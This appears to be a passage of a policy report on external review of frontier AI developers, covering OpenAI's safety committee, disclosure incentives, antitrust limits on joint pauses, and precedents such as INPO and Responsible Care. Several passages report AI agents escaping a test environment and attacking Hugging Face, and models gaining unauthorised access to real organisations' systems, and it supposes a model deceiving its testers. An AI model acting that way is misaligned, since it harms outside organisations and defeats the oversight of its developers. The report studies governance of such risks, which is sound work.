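The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. It guards the text of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) benefits everyone. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the reorganisation go ahead in exchange for 20 concessions. The group calls the result a major loss for the public.

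Under those agreements, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with concerns ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health. OpenAI can't abolish this arrangement by revising a policy, because it made the commitments to two state governments.

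The OpenAI Foundation's board fills its own seats, and for most of the first year every member except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. Two directors who joined both boards also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreements required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only the Foundation. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote there.

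There is better evidence that this committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company hadn't pushed back. If his account is right, the committee has come closer to authority as defined here than the Trust is known to have come, because the company gave way without a public fight. But everyone involved knew the committee could stop a release, and the reasons for the delays and the models concerned are not public.

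In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, after weeks of warning signs inside the company. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about those signs. The committee later took on oversight of the investigation. Its members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff, although the agreements require the company to provide the resources the Foundation reasonably needs. A right to halt a release is much less useful if the committee doesn't know what is happening before the model is ready.

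The board resolution that defines the committee's powers isn't public, although the agreements with the attorneys general are, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security" and need the committee's approval. The committee also doesn't publish reasoned decisions, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which does so in disputes over social media posts.

Some insiders treat the committee as a guardian. Shortly after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety teams, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other internal bodies. They chose these bodies because they are responsible for overseeing safety, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter shows that the committee's appointment gives people with a grievance somewhere to take it, as the Optional Protocol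 does, but not whether management would defer to the committee's answer.

On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI and every other AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He does not ask outsiders to rely on the committee's standing.

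## How do the incentives of firms differ from those of states?

Almost everything researchers know about standing review bodies comes from studying states, and companies have reasons that governments lack for heeding or ignoring a reviewer. The biggest is competition. A frontier AI developer that holds back a model because a panel asked it to could lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that carried on, whereas Chile lost nothing to Argentina when it finally passed its torture law in 2016. Governments also compete over trade, weapons and now AI, but seldom over the matters that human rights committees review.

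### What companies and states have to lose

The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slows alone falls behind. They have also made expensive commitments that only make sense if they keep growing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with much of the spending due years later.

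A company can reincorporate or open a laboratory abroad, whereas a government can leave a treaty but can't move its country. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments can regulate only within their borders. It is unclear how seriously to take the threat of relocation, because data centres are hard to move and a company usually has to follow the rules of any market where it sells. Leaving the review is much easier. If no contract or statute requires its cooperation, a company can stop responding to the panel.

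Companies can also go bankrupt or merge with a rival. Germany will almost certainly still exist at its next dialogue in 2029, but some AI developers may not. A company that is short of money may care little about its reputation three years from now. Fear of failure also gives outsiders power over it, since a lender or a large customer can threaten its existence, which no one in Geneva can do to Germany.

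Unlike most governments, companies are subject to regulators and courts that can make them pay. A panel's finding could therefore cost a company money even if the panel has no powers of its own. This risk gives managers a reason to take the finding seriously, but it also encourages their lawyers to tell the panel as little as possible.

Those lawyers have a point, because a company's public statements can be used against it in a lawsuit. Germany could discuss its figures on operations on intersex children without expecting the discussion to cost it a billion euros. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports on two subscribers who sued over the promise that a premium plan gives "5x or 20x more usage". Anthropic said this meant usage per session and pointed to explanations on its website, but the judge declined to dismiss the case at this stage because those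 explanations were too far removed from the main sales pages. The dispute is not about safety, but a company that has been through it will word its next risk report carefully.

Trade secrets cause a similar problem. Ministries have secrets too, but Germany's surgery figures were of no commercial use to France, whereas a developer's training methods would be very useful to its rivals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and publishing redacted findings. This is sensible, but outside groups can't write a good shadow report about material they aren't allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues also found that developers can substantially influence the timing,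 scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

AI companies also change much faster than states do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may adjust the model or the software around it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, so a panel that returned every eight years would find a very different industry at each review.

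There are few frontier AI developers, so a panel could review each one often. In March 2026 the White House official Ryan Baasch counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), while the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has 173 states parties. Reviewing each state once in eight years means about 22 reviews a year. With the same number of reviews, a panel could examine each of five developers about four times a year, although each review would probably take more work. But having so few developers also makes each withdrawal more serious. The Committee would still have 172 states if one left, whereas a panel that lost one developer may be unable to review the most dangerous model in the world.

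### Who can put pressure on a company?

Reviews of states work largely through voters, courts, opposition politicians and campaign groups. For companies, the nearest equivalents are customers, litigants, rivals and employees. Regulators, investors and insurers can also put pressure on companies, and regulators have the clearest record of changing what AI developers do. In the two months before late July 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials did this with few rules and little transparency. The companies obeyed under coercion, which doesn't show that they would have listened to the same officials without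 those powers.

Litigation has also put pressure on a developer. Authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, and on 20 July 2026 a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). The judge had earlier held that training models on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. The settlement gives other developers a financial reason to check where their books came from. But authors can recognise their own work and show that someone copied it. It would be much harder to sue over the risk of a future catastrophe, because it hasn't yet caused anyone a loss.

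Customers are a company's closest equivalent to voters. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. He is probably right about faults that customers notice, but they are less likely to notice that a model could help a stranger build a weapon, and some may not care.

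Large customers can also push for fewer safeguards. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic risked losing business by keeping its limits, whereas a government that loses votes by ignoring a committee has a reason to improve.

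Rival companies can play a part similar to that of opposition politicians, who gain when a government looks bad. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made the same commitment. In both cases one developer's action seems to have prompted another's within weeks, whereas Chile took seven years over its definition of torture. However, rivals can also pressure each other to release models sooner.

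There is little evidence on investors. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies sometimes act cautiously before going public because they are unsure whether financial markets will approve. This is one observer's guess about motives, and the $517 billion in computing agreements suggests that investors also have a large stake in speed.

Insurers could become more important, because an insurer that has to pay for an accident has a direct interest in preventing it. To encourage auditing in future, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and require explicit cover when buying from developers. There is no well-documented case of an insurer changing a frontier developer's behaviour.

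### The employees' letter

Employees have some of the advantages of campaign groups and, unlike those groups, they know what happens inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of that day's list of signatories has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

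The signatories believed that AI might soon speed up its own development so much that no one could understand or control the results. They wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development. They didn't ask any company to pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagreed among themselves. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later.

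The letter seems better described as employees and executives lobbying Washington together than as employees persuading their employers. Amodei signed a request that his own staff were also making. OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. This was hardly a concession, since Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

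The letter may still have had an indirect effect. In a 4 September statement, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to coordinate on pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay with nearly the same title as the letter. But he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons, and the attack had alarmed people before the letter came out, so nobody can tell how much the letter added.

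Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an earlier letter urging their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure to loosen limits on military use. This was a harder test, because their managers may not have wanted the same thing. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, and it isn't clear that the letter changed either company's position.

Employees would be most useful to a review panel as sources. A researcher could tell the panel that a risk report left out a failed test, much as KOK could contradict the German government on trafficking. The 267 anonymous signatures suggest that speaking up would take some courage. Some people would not put their names even to a statement that Anthropic's chief executive had signed, although they may have had reasons other than fear of their employers.

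### When does it pay to disclose a problem?

A simple model helps to show how these pressures affect candour. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a developer finds a serious problem that outsiders don't know about. If it reports the problem, it pays a cost D, such as lost sales, a delayed release and legal fees. If it conceals the problem, there is a chance p that someone finds out, and the company then suffers a loss S. A company that only wants to minimise its expected loss reports the problem when

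p × S > D.

If D is $200 million and S is $1 billion, reporting has a lower expected cost than concealment only when p exceeds 0.2. If managers think the chance of discovery is only 0.1, concealment has an expected cost of $100 million, half the cost of reporting, so they keep quiet. The table shows what could change their minds.

| Situation | p | S | D | Expected loss from concealing | Cheaper choice |
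| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.1 | $1 billion | $200 million | $100 million | Conceal |
| Reviewers get access to internal records | 0.3 | $1 billion | $200 million | $300 million | Report |
| A law adds a heavy penalty for concealment | 0.1 | $3 billion | $200 million | $300 million | Report |
| All rivals report at the same time | 0.1 | $1 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Report |
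| Smaller changes to all three | 0.15 | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $225 million | Report |

The changes in the last row are enough only in combination. A panel with moderate access, a modest law and a common reporting date may therefore achieve as much as one very intrusive inspector.

Reviewer access matters most for problems that have no victim outside the company. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests, so OpenAI would have had little chance of keeping the attack secret for long. But if a model deceives its testers and stays on the company's own systems, no outside company will notice. Only staff or an evaluator with access to the records could raise p much above zero.

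A law encourages companies to report a problem only if it punishes concealment more than the problem itself. If a company pays the same damages either way, admitting the problem only means paying sooner. Some laws may even discourage reporting, because plaintiffs can use what the company admits. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the use of reports in court, at least when the company reported promptly.

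Simultaneous reporting reduces the disadvantage of disclosing a problem, because a company that reports alone looks worse than rivals with the same problem. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sharing companies' safety reports only with developers that contribute their own. Commercially sensitive facts about training would go to the government alone. The first measure would offset some of the disadvantage of reporting by giving a company information in return, and the second would reduce it by protecting the company's secrets.

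Anthropic's search of its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure fits this part of the model, since the second company to report such escapes attracts less blame than the first. But Anthropic had just learned that such escapes could happen, and may simply have wanted to know whether any had.

The model leaves out the possibility that a company doesn't look for problems. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That seems to have been an honest mistake, but a company that faces heavy penalties for hiding problems it knows about might prefer not to find them. A panel would therefore have to ask what the company had searched for as well as what it had found.

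The three quantities may also differ greatly in size. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement suggests that a loss of $1 billion is realistic, but that is small for a company that investors value at around $1 trillion. If reporting a problem meant delaying a flagship model and losing the lead, D could easily be several billion dollars. If D is larger than S, the company does better to conceal the problem even if discovery is certain, so giving reviewers more access will not remove the incentive to conceal it.

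The inequality also applies to governments. The penalty for being caught, S, is low, since it is often no more than an embarrassing paragraph in the concluding observations. But the harm from disclosure, D, may also be low, because other states rarely take advantage of an honest report. The probability of being caught, p, is high where campaigners can safely write shadow reports. This may be partly why democracies admit more than autocracies, which can silence both their victims and their critics.

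### Competition law limits what companies can promise each other

States can agree in a treaty to accept the same limits, but competing companies that make a similar agreement may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. But a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without looking at their effects. Felstead thinks a joint pause in AI development could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

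He explains the risk with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers are told and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a contract to pause together. Separate contracts between each developer and one shared auditor are easier to defend, but still not safe, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a promise to pause more credible, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

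A safety purpose may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI may be different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before a court decides this, and the risk of treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' loss) if the company loses.

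On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of paying users. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had largely coordinated on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Amodei had written in his essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin work.

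Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. They also cited the employees' letter, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*. They accept that any company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation, but they object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. In November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the public statements amounted to an agreement.

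AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but officials have been unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which quotes him, also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law already allows it. Mistral, a smaller French developer, said that some incumbents were pushing for rules that would favour them over competitors.

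This suspicion is reasonable, because companies have used joint standards to avoid improving their products. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If AI developers jointly wrote the text for a review panel, they might agree on safeguards that suited the least careful of them. Competition law could protect the public from such an agreement.

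The companies could still get clearer antitrust advice. In December 2024 the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they would challenge a particular plan. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but saw value in guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

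Much of what a review panel does would probably be safe under antitrust law. A 2014 policy statement from the antitrust agencies treats the exchange of technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to cause problems, provided companies don't also exchange prices or business plans. A panel could sign a separate contract with each developer, keep each developer's secrets from the others and publish its findings. Each company would then decide for itself how to respond.

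Competition law therefore allows for authority in the sense used here. Two rival developers may each delay a model because they respect the panel's judgement, as long as neither has promised the other to do so. But neither can be sure the other will delay, so they face the prisoner's dilemma again. Legislation would be a cleaner solution, because obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy, but Felstead considers it the least likely one in the near term.

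### Are companies easier or harder to move than states?

Companies are arguably easier to influence than states, first because fewer people have to agree. A chief executive can order a new test this week without building a coalition or winning a senate vote. Companies can't claim sovereignty, and they already answer to governments that can suspend their products. Their staff know a great deal and sometimes speak up. A panel reviewing five companies could also return to each one often enough for its members to remember what the company told them last time.

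A company may lose its place in the market by following good advice, and it has defensible reasons for disclosing little, such as trade secrets and legal risk. It also has no voters to answer to. If the review is voluntary, the company can leave, and if the panel works from the company's own safety framework, the company can rewrite that framework. A chief executive can adopt a recommendation in a week but can drop it just as fast, while a reform that a parliament has passed is harder to undo.

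Which argument is stronger depends mostly on what the panel recommends. Searching old transcripts for escapes takes a company some staff time, and Anthropic did it without a panel's recommendation. Companies are probably easier to persuade than most governments on requests like this. But if the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, a company has little reason to delay its best model by three months on a panel's advice unless it expects its rivals to wait too.

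Governments can create that expectation by imposing the same requirement on every developer in their territory, and separate contracts between each developer and the same panel might create it to a lesser extent. Neither would bind a foreign developer that stayed outside both arrangements. Without either, a panel might still improve testing and reporting, especially if its evaluators could see internal records and companies could admit problems without giving plaintiffs grounds to sue. It would probably have much less influence over when models are released.

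## What happened when companies accepted standing reviewers?

Companies in other industries have accepted standing reviewers for decades, with very uneven results. American nuclear utilities began inspecting one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Technology companies joined human rights groups in a scheme that assesses how the companies respond to government demands, and Meta paid for a board that can overrule it on individual posts. None of these reviewers can fine a company, so each has needed another source of influence.

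### Nuclear utilities and the regulator behind their reviewer

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulations wasn't enough for utilities, and recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to license, inspect and fine them.

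The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how the two bodies worked side by side in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months, against objectives more demanding than the NRC's minimum. Experienced staff from other utilities join its inspection teams, so a shift supervisor may face questions from someone who does the same job at another utility. INPO expects plants to meet its objectives but doesn't prescribe how. It has no legal authority over the utilities.

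INPO also gives each plant a confidential rating from 1 to 5 and shares the ratings with the chief executives of all the utilities at a private annual meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who know it. Those colleagues care because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. INPO cited this shared risk in an account of itself that the NRC published, and said the industry had given it ample authority to press individual members for change.

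Although the evaluation reports are secret, the regulator can see them. GAO found that each NRC inspector stationed at a plant had to read INPO's report there, compare it with the NRC's own findings, and check that the utility had reported every significant safety problem to the NRC. The inspector could not take the report away or use it as a basis for regulatory action. This let INPO write frankly while keeping the regulator informed.

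INPO has occasionally gone further. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, it twice revealed an assessment to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had pressed the owners for years without much success. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. In January 1988, with the plant still closed and earning nothing, INPO's president sent the utility's board a damning letter about its management. This time the board listened, and within months the company's two most senior executives had left.

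Insurance adds a smaller but steadier pressure. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) cites a rating agency's statement that one mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers essentially all US nuclear utility property. The utilities own this insurer, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly rated plant therefore pays higher premiums every year and can't easily switch insurers.

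Plants did improve a great deal. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant in the early 1980s had about seven automatic shutdowns a year and generated 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced. By 2010 a typical plant had no automatic shutdowns a year and generated more than 90 per cent. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of its work from the effects of stricter regulation after Three Mile Island or of what utilities learned by running the same reactors for thirty years. Utilities also earn more when their plants don't shut down, so INPO was often asking for something its members wanted anyway.

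The reviews did not catch everything either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in years of visits.

The arrangement also left the public with less information. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year about possible safety problems, but in about 12 cases over two years it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's are not public. In one of these cases, INPO had warned plants about wrongly set relief valves, which could leak and disable a safety system. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. It also found that in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of management inspection because INPO was doing something similar. A private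 reviewer can therefore weaken public oversight even when the regulator doesn't formally rely on it.

INPO has since gained a small role in diplomacy. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States prepared for peer review by other governments, includes a section by INPO on what the industry does to keep its plants safe.

King and Lenox attribute INPO's reported success partly to the NRC, which could punish utilities that didn't cooperate. They also point out that INPO had few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. Most utilities then had a regional monopoly, so a plant manager in Illinois could explain a better maintenance routine to a colleague in Georgia without losing customers.

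### Chemical companies without an outside check

The chemical industry also had a shared reputation to protect. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between individual companies, so even a careful company could suffer for its competitors' accidents.

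The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care. Its members ratified the programme in 1989, and every member has to take part. The original version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required practices without specifying the results a company should achieve. For example, the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could meet this by redesigning a production line or, as King and Lenox note, by using less paper in its offices.

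Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody from outside checked it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to penalize each other.

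King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the chemicals that each plant releases, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same industry. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but these were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

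Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved their relative emissions more slowly. The second finding is less certain because it disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That test is stricter, but it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They therefore advise caution about saying that Responsible Care made its members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them improve faster than other companies.

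The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully have reported great progress under Responsible Care. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up, possibly because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. After an accident, a careless company could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. However, members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly.

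Two later studies covering 1988 to 2001 found that membership had opposite effects on pollution and accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, equal to about four years of the industry's average progress of 4 per cent a year. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

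If companies followed the code where it served their own interests, that would explain the difference between pollution and accidents. An explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its staff and stops production, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

### Did certification help?

Critics of Responsible Care had long asked for an outside check. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of the plants called, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit the companies or look for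 breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants could and would provide the information.

In June 2002 the association approved certification by independent auditors. When Lenox presented further research that year, the association replied that it had modernised its management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification, with the first round due by the end of 2007, and to renew it every three years. This gave researchers an unusually good test of outside checks, because they could compare members with other companies before and after certification became compulsory.

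*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) studied 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions. Its published results don't support an earlier draft's suggestion that certified plants cut their pollution by more.

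A study can find no significant effect even when there is a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. The members may also have had less room to improve by then. Li and colleagues found that the programme's early advantage on accidents was no longer visible between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up. But the auditors certified management practices, so a company could have excellent procedures for tracking its emissions, pass the audit, and go on emitting as much as before. Reviewers of AI developers could make the same mistake if they checked that a company had a process for assessing dangerous capabilities but not whether the assessments were any good.

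The association's own figures are much more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses among members' employees has fallen by more than 26 per cent since 2017, and describes members as three times safer than the chemical business overall. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004 and a 24 per cent reduction since 2017 in the most serious class of process safety events, such as large leaks. These figures don't show what Responsible Care contributed. Members tend to be large companies, which might have good safety records without it. King and Lenox's study also shows how an industry-wide improvement can look like the success of a programme.

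### Technology companies and a board they share with their critics

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) tried to give outsiders more say from the beginning. Technology companies, investors, academics and human rights groups founded it in 2008 to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand that companies censor content or hand over users' data. Local law may require what international human rights standards forbid, and the companies wanted a common way to handle such demands. Human Rights First (2014), a campaign group with a seat on GNI's board, called the first report on company assessments a major milestone.

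The procedure resembles a treaty committee's review, except that it takes place in private. According to the Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s *Assessment Toolkit*, independent assessors examine each company's policies every two to three years, along with a selection of real cases, such as a government's request for a user's emails. The company can then correct factual errors and suggest some redactions before the report goes further, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. A group of GNI members makes an initial determination and the board makes the final one. Since the board includes company representatives, the reviewed companies help judge one another, as governments do in a peer review.

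The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has tried to involve more of its members in company assessments. Its membership had grown much faster than its board, so it opened the first stage to all members willing to accept training and confidentiality rules. GNI's *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* describes a separate task force for each company, which reads the assessors' report, makes the initial determination and proposes recommendations.

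Google, Microsoft and Yahoo went through the first full assessments, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) published the results in January 2014. Its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) said that, as far as GNI knew, no organisation had reviewed cases of this kind before. It also said that the companies had withheld some information from the assessors, citing attorney-client privilege. A company's lawyers usually handle government demands, so this privilege can cover the records an assessor most needs.

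The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, had resigned a few months earlier. Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance had shown that governments could forbid companies from discussing some of the most important demands they received, so the group no longer felt able to vouch for a review that couldn't cover those demands.

The scheme still kept growing. The 2018/2019 cycle covered eleven companies, including Facebook, Nokia and Vodafone, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. The Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that the next cycle also covered eleven and that a public summary came out in October 2023. The initiative's *Assessment Reports* page lists four completed cycles.

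In all four, the board found that every company was meeting its obligations. This may be because the companies that join already take human rights seriously and prepare carefully for an assessment. But the test is also easy to pass. Under the Global Network Initiative's rules, a company passes if it is honestly trying to follow the principles and is getting better at it. A company with serious failings could therefore meet the standard by showing that it had fewer than last time. The board can recommend changes, but readers of the public summary can't tell how close any company came to failing.

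GNI may still do some good that its verdicts don't show. Employees who handle government demands have to explain their decisions to an assessor, much as German officials had to explain theirs to the Human Rights Committee. The employees may refuse a dubious request more readily if they expect someone to ask about it. Outsiders can't easily check this because the demands and refusals are mostly secret.

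### Meta's Oversight Board

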